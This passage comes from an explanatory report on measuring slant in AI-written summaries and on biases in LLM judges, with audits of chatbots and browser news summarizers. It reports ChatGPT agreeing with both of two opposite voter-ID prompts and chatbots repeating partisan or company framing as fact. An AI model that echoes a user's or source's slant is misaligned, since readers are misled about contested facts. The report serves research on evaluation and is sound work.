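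Now suppose that a real abstract beats the statistician's and loses to the student's. With only those two results, the best-fitting score is halfway between the two personas, at −0.43. The model then predicts how the same abstract would do against others:

| Persona | Score | Strength (π) | Chance that the real abstract wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic with harsh reviews | −3.933 | 0.02 | 97% |
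| Overly cautious statistician | −1.840 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Sleep-deprived PhD student | 0.976 | 2.65 | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2.032 | 7.63 | 8% |

Each further comparison makes the estimate more precise. An abstract that won all 30 comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score, so Qiu and colleagues assume that extreme scores are unlikely.

They applied the method to 8,485 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference between 2017 and 2025. The scores formed roughly a bell curve from −4.74 to 4.53. For comparison, they had a model read each abstract alongside the paper's methods and results and rate how much the abstract overclaimed, from 1 to 10. Those ratings clustered at 2 and 3.

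To test whether the choice of personas mattered, the researchers randomly split the panel into two groups of 15 and scored every paper with each group. Across 1,000 random splits, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.89. They also asked 42 people with computer science degrees to compare 69 pairs of abstracts, with about six people judging each pair. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88.4% of the pairs.

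The 0.89 agreement between the two halves of the panel shows that the method is consistent, but not that its judgments are correct. GPT-4o judged for both halves, so any bias it has, such as mistaking technical vocabulary for bold claims, would make them agree just as a real difference would. The human check addresses this problem better, but only 24 of its 69 pairs included an abstract by a paper's actual authors. The other 45 compared two personas, such as a cautious statistician and an enthusiast, which are easy to tell apart.

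The scores had almost no correlation with peer reviewers' ratings (−0.015), as a measure of style separate from substance should. Meaningless scores would also show no correlation, but these scores predicted attention, with each extra point on the scale associated with about 25 more citations after controlling for reviewers' ratings, field and year. The direct ratings predicted fewer citations, if anything.

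### A scale for summaries

The same design could work for summaries. For the heater, a researcher would write a fact sheet from the press release and the test report. A model would write 30 summaries of the fact sheet, as personas ranging from the company's press officer to a lawyer for its customers. A judge would compare these summaries in pairs, and then compare Summary A and Summary B with each of the 30.

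The judge should pick the summary that is more favorable to the company instead of rating boldness. A boldness scale, like the arousal ratings in *NeuS*, would probably miss soothing phrases such as "precautionary pause". The personas would also need freedom to leave facts out.

The fact sheet can be slanted, just as a list of key facts can. If the fact sheet were based only on the press release, Summary A would look ordinary. Qiu and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because a persona can't report a failed experiment that researchers left out of their paper.

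Before relying on such a scale, a researcher should test it on cases with known answers. Summaries that copy a flattering release should score higher than summaries that copy a plain version of it, and paraphrases that leave the slant unchanged should score the same. Changing "a precautionary pause" to "what it calls a precautionary pause" should lower the score. People should also agree with the judge on close pairs, not just on pairs as far apart as the press officer's and the lawyer's. Even then, the scale would rank summaries without showing which is neutral. In Qiu and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the original authors, so the middle of the panel did not represent plain description.

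### Narrower questions about spin

A judge's answer is easier to check when the question is more specific than "Is this slanted?" In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, for example, Ajdovec and colleagues gave models the primary outcome a trial had planned to measure and an outcome it reported, and asked whether the two matched. A mismatch can be a sign of outcome switching, in which researchers play down the result they set out to measure and promote another.

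One person had labeled the pairs, which came from published trial reports. A pair counts as a mismatch if, for example, the trial planned to measure "pain severity and knee range of motion" but reported only "pain". The researchers used 300 pairs to develop their prompts and 2,496 to test four small open models: OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The best system, a vote among three of the models, was right on 90% of the test pairs. A program that always answered "different" would have been right on 79%, because that share of the pairs were mismatches. The vote's F1 score, which combines the share of matches it found with how often its "match" verdicts were correct, was 0.78. Older BERT models that other researchers had trained for this task scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on data that still contained duplicates. The published figures imply that the vote caught about 93% of the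 mismatches but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the matching pairs as mismatches.

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to reject partly reported outcomes, the share of matching pairs that Llama 3 recognized fell from 58% to 33%.

The system covers a small part of spin. Someone has to extract the outcomes first, and the system doesn't check for conclusions that go beyond the statistics, unjustified causal claims or results extended to other kinds of patients. It would miss "as effective as" in the breast cancer abstract, because that phrase misstates the result without changing the outcome.

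In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, first showing it only the abstract's conclusions and later the whole abstract. This is a way to look for spin without asking the model about it. If the conclusions alone lead a capable model to the wrong answer, they may mislead people too.

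OpenAI's o1 was wrong in this way about 10 of the 104 trials that had missed their endpoint. Six of the conclusions never mentioned the primary endpoint, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed the primary result with secondary ones. The other two were false alarms, in which the conclusion correctly named the better treatment but o1 failed to identify it as the control. The researchers didn't measure how much spin the method missed, and they note that spin has no agreed ground truth.

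This approach suits summaries well. A researcher could ask a model, "Did the test find a safety problem?", once after reading only Summary A and once after reading the press release and the test report. If the answers differed, that would show that the summary had left a misleading impression, and the model would never have to rate slant.

### What sways a judge

Information other than the text itself can affect an LLM judge's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested this by changing only the stated author. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short texts on contested topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every text under ten conditions, such as no named author, "a person from France" or another AI model, which produced 192,000 ratings.

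When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%. When Germani and Spitale attributed the texts to "a person from China", DeepSeek's average fell by 6.18 percentage points. On international politics, the average fell by about 24 points for DeepSeek, about 14 for Grok 2 and less than 3 for o3-mini. DeepSeek scored one text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was assessing whether the author was typical instead of assessing the argument.

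Most of the other labels had little effect. Attributing a text to an AI model, for example, lowered agreement by less than one point. The study measured agreement rather than slant, but a judge could make the same kind of substitution with a press release and rate it as slanted because companies usually flatter themselves.

Reading the judge's explanation won't reliably expose such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favored answers labeled "expert" over those labeled "unknown". Swapping the two labels changed how often judges chose the first answer by up to 18 percentage points, yet their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels.

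The wording of the question matters too. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges the same question in positive and negative form, such as "Is this text toxic?" and "Is this text non-toxic?" A judge that gives the same answer to both has contradicted itself. Contradiction rates ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Across three runs of an unchanged question, GPT-5-mini's answers differed only 0.8% of the time, so random variation explains little of the 5.69%.

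As judges, Llama models tended to answer yes and OpenAI's models tended to answer no. In one case, GPT-5 labeled a response as giving concrete help with a forbidden request and also as avoiding such help. The tests covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and attempts to get around safety rules. Slant may well be harder to judge because its boundaries are vaguer. If one summarizer appears to slant 3 percentage points more of its summaries than another, results from a single wording of the question are weak evidence of a real difference.

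The definition in the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people and four models rate news articles for bias from 1 to 6. Some used a definition of "linguistic bias" as biased word choice, and others used one that described it as demeaning labels. Changing the definition shifted people's average ratings by up to 0.84 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.13 and GPT-4o's by 1.47. Two studies can therefore report different "bias" scores for the same articles because they define bias differently.

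Loaded text can also sway the model that judges it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real. Four recent Chinese models rated how serious each event was on a five-point scale. Emotional wording raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a plain headline, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, which may account for part of the increase.

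The models were influenced by the emotional headlines even though they rated them as more misleading than the plain ones, just as the models that could spot spin in cancer abstracts still repeated it.

Adding the article to the headline cut the bias in severity ratings by 54% to 80%. If those percentages apply to the effect of emotional wording, about 0.2 to 0.35 points of it remained. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the differences between models are uncertain. For summaries, the result supports giving the judge the full source. That would need to include the test report, because the heater company's press release calls the pause precautionary, as Summary A does, and adding only the release might strengthen the bias.

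### Checks on the judge

The cheapest safeguard is to ask the question both ways. A researcher asks "Does this summary favor the company?" and then "Does this summary avoid favoring the company?", and has a person review any contradictory answers. This doubles the cost of querying the model, but it reveals a tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the summary. It does not detect a model that consistently treats "precautionary" as neutral. In pairwise comparisons, researchers can present each pair in both orders for the same purpose, as Licht and colleagues did.

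Hiding names from the judge removes one possible influence on its scores, and comparing scores with and without the names shows how much they mattered. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news release on Germani and Spitale's study, recommends running the same question both ways. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of how evenly models treat countries. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared answers about the same imaginary conflict with the two countries' roles swapped. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly, so the names don't explain those results. The same may not hold for another judge, as DeepSeek's ratings of the Taiwan text show.

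The researcher should replace the company's name in a summary with a placeholder rather than deleting the mention. Deleting "the company says" would make the company's description read as the summary's own, and the judge is supposed to detect that difference, among others.

Abboud and colleagues also measured how much scores differ when nothing important has changed. They compared answers about fictional countries and, separately, reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. Both checks produced some apparent unevenness, so they looked at how much more appeared with countries in conflict. A study of summaries could have the judge compare two summaries of the same release, then count only differences larger than the ones found in that comparison.

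Scoring with a second judge from another company shows which findings depend on the choice of judge, though both judges can miss the same slant. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges separately scored how far models' answers followed loaded terms and premises in the question. All 60 effects were positive whichever judge scored them, and the judges largely agreed on which were larger. In *JANUS*, replacing the judge raised the measured effect from 0.185 to 0.294 for one model's text and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another's. Both studies support using judges to compare summaries but give little reason to trust the absolute size of a score.

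Only human labels can reveal a mistake that all the model judges make. In *JANUS*, a person checked 100 of the judge's decisions on whether wording favored an institution, and agreed with 79. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge had scored the wording as more favorable to the institution than the person did. A researcher who knows this can correct for it.

But human labels are less reliable when people disagree about them. Wessel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among people using the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias and only 0.17 for linguistic bias, the category closest to loaded wording. With agreement that low, one person's label is weak evidence of whether the judge was right about a given summary. A researcher would need several people to label each summary and a narrower question, such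 as whether the summary states "precautionary" as fact or attributes it to the company.

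## Audits of chatbots and news summarizers in public use

In most of the tests described so far, researchers gave a model a chosen text and their own instructions. An audit tests the finished product, including its search engine, its hidden instructions and whichever model the company is running at the time, so it shows what people receive. But auditors usually can't change one part of a product while keeping the rest fixed, so audits are better at showing that slanted answers occur than at explaining them. The results also depend on who chose the questions and who judged the answers, and several auditors have a stake in what they find.

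### Partisan sites among the sources

In September 2026, Politico Magazine published an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots about US elections and checked whether the answers cited any of 12 partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that pose as local news outlets. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers did, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

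Judging by the percentages, each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of its answers and Grok in 7. The other five chatbots ranged from 9 to 13, which is too close to rank them. It is fairer to calculate the disclosure rate from the 81 answers that cited such a site, because the other 87 had nothing to disclose. That makes the rate one in 81, or just over 1%.

A chatbot that attributes a claim to a site such as The Alaska Independent may still give readers no reason to discount it. An organization called American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. Neither site's name reveals its backer, and the similarly named Juneau Independent has no connection with The Alaska Independent.

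However, a chatbot can cite a site without adopting its slant. A chatbot that cites The Alaska Independent might be using it for the date of a debate, reporting its praise of a candidate as the site's opinion, or repeating that praise as fact. NewsGuard's count doesn't distinguish between these uses, and it wouldn't include a chatbot that repeated the praise without a citation. The audit also didn't isolate the effect of the sites' wording, which would require a comparison answer written without the sites, as in the experiments with planted passages.

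NewsGuard chose the prompts and judged the answers, and Novaknown's account names the chatbots but not their model versions. NewsGuard also has a financial interest in whether people think chatbots need source labels, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that it advertises as showing its trust scores next to the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite. This conflict of interest matters less for the count than for the choice of prompts, since anyone can check whether an answer links to a particular site. If the prompts covered subjects on which the 12 sites had published, the 48.2% figure may be well above the rate a voter would see with ordinary questions.

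Left-leaning sites appeared in about 61 answers and right-leaning ones in about 20. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the difference may reflect the supply of articles rather than a bias in the chatbots.

A test by the US broadcaster NPR comes closer to showing that a chatbot adopts the slant of its sources. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT drew on a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability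 plan." It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

ChatGPT made this judgment in its own voice, and it may be true if McCann's rivals had published less. The example doesn't establish whether ChatGPT adopted the claim from the Beacon or introduced the slant itself by comparing the pages it found, some of which came from one side. NPR wrote the questions and reviewed the answers, and Bot Mutiny's account doesn't specify the version of ChatGPT.

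### Browser summaries of the news

A browser's summary feature allows a cleaner test because it summarizes the page the reader has open, so an auditor can compare the summary with its source. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity Comet.

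The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 political articles dated January 2024 to June 2025 from each of 15 US outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in three browsers and requested a summary through each browser's default function. All three gave usable summaries of 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

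This design didn't require the researchers to ask any questions. They used language models for much of the judging, GPT-5.5 for accuracy and GPT-5.2 for political slant, anger and fear. The study lists the exact browser versions but not the versions of the models inside them. It also excludes Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages, so the results don't cover some of the most partisan material a reader might open.

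On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. These figures measure faithfulness to the article, and much of the unsupported material was imprecise wording or added background that tended to be true. The researchers estimate that less than 1% of all sentences contained made-up claims. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences, and accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

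GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right, based on framing, tone and evaluative language. The table shows how often each browser's summaries of left-leaning or right-leaning articles were more neutral than the originals, and how often its summaries of angry articles were less angry.

| Browser | Sentences with full support | Left-leaning articles toned down | Right-leaning articles toned down | Angry articles toned down |
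|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% | 73% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% | 42% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% | 53% |

Edge was the most accurate browser, but it also changed the slant of articles most often. Choosing among these browsers by accuracy would therefore mean choosing the one that departs furthest from the tone of its sources. Edge was also the only one to treat the two political sides differently on this scale.

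Across the three browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones had summaries more neutral than the original, while 94.7% of neutral articles had neutral summaries. For an average browser, about 1,650 articles had less slanted summaries and about 440 neutral articles had slanted ones. The summaries were less slanted overall, as the paper's title states, but roughly 70% of slanted articles had summaries that were at least as slanted. The scale doesn't record whether those summaries attributed the slant to the outlet or adopted it.

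Some of the changes are probably labeling errors. In a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, 80% of GPT-5.2's ideology labels matched a human annotator's. Most of the mismatches were one point apart on the scale, but a one-point change is enough to count as toning down.

### Praise for Republicans

GPT-5.2 also labeled each text as positive, neutral or negative toward each party. Praise and criticism of Democrats faded at similar rates, but praise of Republicans faded much more often than criticism of them did.

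| Article's stance | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The Republican gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge, at 53% against 24%. Xia and colleagues think the gap may come from differences in how the articles express support and criticism. For example, if articles praised Republicans mainly with adjectives but criticized them by reporting court rulings, a summary that kept the facts and dropped the adjectives would lose more praise than criticism.

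Labeling errors could also contribute to the gap, because the pro-Republican group is much smaller than the anti-Republican group. If GPT-5.2 had mislabeled 200 neutral articles as pro-Republican and 200 as anti-Republican, but had correctly labeled their summaries neutral, all 400 would count as toned down. Excluding them would lower the pro-Republican rate from 41% to 23%, but the anti-Republican rate only from 23% to 19%. Errors on that scale are possible, since the model's labels matched the annotator's in 82% of cases for this measure. But the same correction would create a gap for Democrats where the study found almost none, so errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

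The average browser toned down a larger share of pro-Republican articles (41.2% of 835, or about 344) than of anti-Republican ones (22.6% of 4,203, or about 950), but it toned down more anti-Republican articles in total. Leaving aside the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side, someone who read all the summaries would therefore see slightly less negative coverage of Republicans than someone who read all the articles. The party may benefit slightly, even though writers who praise it have more reason to complain about the browsers than writers who criticize it.

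### Is toning down neutral?

Xia and colleagues present toning down as both a possible benefit and a possible harm. It could help because partisan coverage can increase hostility between parties, and negative coverage makes people feel worse and drives some of them away from the news. Readers who ask for a summary may also want to know what happened without the outlet's opinion of it. A summary that drops a loaded adjective also avoids adopting it, unlike Summary A of the heater release.

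The objection is that tone carries information. Journalists use emphasis and strong language to convey that something is urgent or important, and their wording can make their own views easier to recognize. If a journalist writes with alarm about a dangerous heater, a calm summary favors the manufacturer. By this reasoning, toning down an article slants the summary toward whoever the article criticized.

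Readers of an openly partisan article can see that they should be careful. A summary that removes the article's insults but leaves out the same facts might look more balanced than it is, and a scale based on tone would probably record this as an improvement.

Neither view can be right for every article, because strong language may or may not fit the evidence. Xia and colleagues compared summaries with articles, not with the events behind them, so their results can't show how often toning down the language made the news more accurate. Comparing each summary with several outlets' reports of the same event, and with any official records, would help measure this. Summarizers could also avoid much of the problem by attributing strong judgments to the newspaper.

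The reduction in slant can be consistent with the finding in *Frame In, Frame Out* that most capable models framed political news more often than human summarizers did, because one result compares summaries with the source article and the other compares them with human summaries. Suppose an article calls the heater company reckless, a browser's summary refers to "mounting questions" about its heaters, and a journalist's summary reports only that sales stopped after 14 failures. The browser's summary is milder than the article but more framed than the journalist's. The studies also measured different things, political lean in one and framing in the other. The phrase "mounting questions" is a frame, but it doesn't lean left or right. Most of the systems in *Frame In, Frame Out* were also several years older than the browsers.

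### Two tests of political balance

In other audits in 2026, chatbots answered political questions without being given an article. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and reports in *Introducing NewsBench* that almost a quarter of the answers failed its neutrality test. The Washington Post ran a smaller test in which a reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model versions and some of the percentages below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

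| Chatbot | Direction of neutrality failures (Forum AI) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Left 16 times as often as right | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude | Left 13 times as often as right | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Gemini | Left 5 times as often as right | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | Right 4 times as often as left | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

Forum AI found that Grok's failures mostly leaned right, but in the Post's test Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. The two tests used different questions, answer formats and judges, so a chatbot's overall lean depends partly on the test. Forum AI's ratios also don't show how often each chatbot failed, since 13 failures to the left and 1 to the right give the same ratio as 1,300 and 100.

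Forum AI ran the test itself, using its own AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. It describes the answers as "expert-judged," but The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the startup's own AI model did the grading. Repeating "expert-judged" without that explanation would mean adopting the description of a company with a stake in the results. Forum AI names GPT-5.5 in one example but otherwise refers to the chatbots by product name. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to review the underlying data.

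Two prompts in the Forum AI test work much like a matched pair, with one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each prompt, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both prompts without endorsing either. Since only the user's wording changed, a fixed political lean can't explain ChatGPT's reversal. The reversal suggests that a chatbot can adopt a characterization from its user as well as from a document.

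Forum AI also found that more than 45% of answers cited at least one commercial source. On a question about liberals' views of gun regulation, Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer. As with NewsGuard's audit, the citation alone doesn't show whether the answers repeated the retailer's views or how they described the retailer.

The Post used questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford instead of writing its own, which made it harder to choose questions that would produce a striking result. It asked each question five times to check that the answers were consistent. But it reached the models through their programming interfaces and limited answers to 30 words, so it didn't test the chatbots exactly as people use them. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post also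 disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI.

The 30-word limit makes the test more relevant to summaries, which also have to leave things out. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, so 30 words is enough for two arguments. Giving both sides may not always be right, though. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Many scholars argue that a middle position is itself political, and The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. However, an earlier survey of 10,000 Americans by the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers found that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

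Neither test had a source text to compare the answers with. The tests can show that a model favors one side when asked for its view of a tax policy, but not that it would slant a summary of an article about that policy. Models' stated opinions only weakly match their edits of social media posts, which is a good reason not to assume that those opinions would carry over to summaries.

### Journalists as judges

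In a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC study of AI assistants, journalists in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU reports that 45% had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of responses, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

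The gap between those two figures means that some answers with serious sourcing problems had no major accuracy problem, so a check of facts alone would have passed them. The journalists also assessed whether answers separated opinion from fact, and the EBU lists editorialization as a separate type of failure. That category covers wording like ChatGPT's added description of Trump's tariff methods as "simplistic, even flawed."

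However, the 31% is not a rate of adoption. It includes missing and incorrect sources, which can occur in answers with no slant. It can also miss adoption, since a chatbot may link to the right article and still present an interviewee's opinion as fact, as Copilot did with the praise of NATO. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, but this was largely because of its sourcing and doesn't show that it was the most slanted of the four.

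News organizations ran this test and supplied the judges. Few other annotators could match the judges' expertise in attribution, but the organizations have a stake in the result, and EBU uses the findings to argue that publishers need more control over how AI companies use their content. EBU's announcement names the assistant products but not the model versions, and all of the assistants have changed since 2025.

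### Good at rejecting false claims

Chatbots do better with false claims. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). For example, one question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

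NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. NPR named the products but not the model versions. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse overall, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers still provided useful context.

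A year earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time. The two results don't establish a trend, because the tools, questions and scoring differed. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different answers, partly because reliable reporting on a false claim takes time to appear.

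That dependence on later reporting is one reason why a chatbot's success at rejecting falsehoods is weak evidence about slant. A chatbot can reject the monastery story because other sources contradict it, but nothing contradicts the claim that "93% of our heaters passed."

NPR's scoring wouldn't catch the problem either. To count as a full debunk, an answer had to open with a direct and accurate response, analyze the premise or sourcing accurately, and reach the correct conclusion. Suppose someone asked whether the heater company had stopped sales, and a chatbot answered, "Yes. The company's press release confirms that it has begun a precautionary pause." That answer would meet all three conditions while presenting the company's phrase "precautionary pause" as fact.

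One of NPR's examples involves emphasis. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the false story to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk, so its judges did consider where the caveat appeared. They could do so because they knew the story was false. To judge an accurate but slanted answer this way, someone would have to decide beforehand which fact should come first.

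Chatbots sometimes flag when a source has a stake in a story. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Yet in NewsGuard's election audit two months later, at most one of the 17 ChatGPT answers that cited a partisan site identified it as partisan. The petition question involved a disputed number from well-known propaganda outlets, which is a much stronger cue for flagging the source than a new site with a local-sounding name and no obvious falsehoods.
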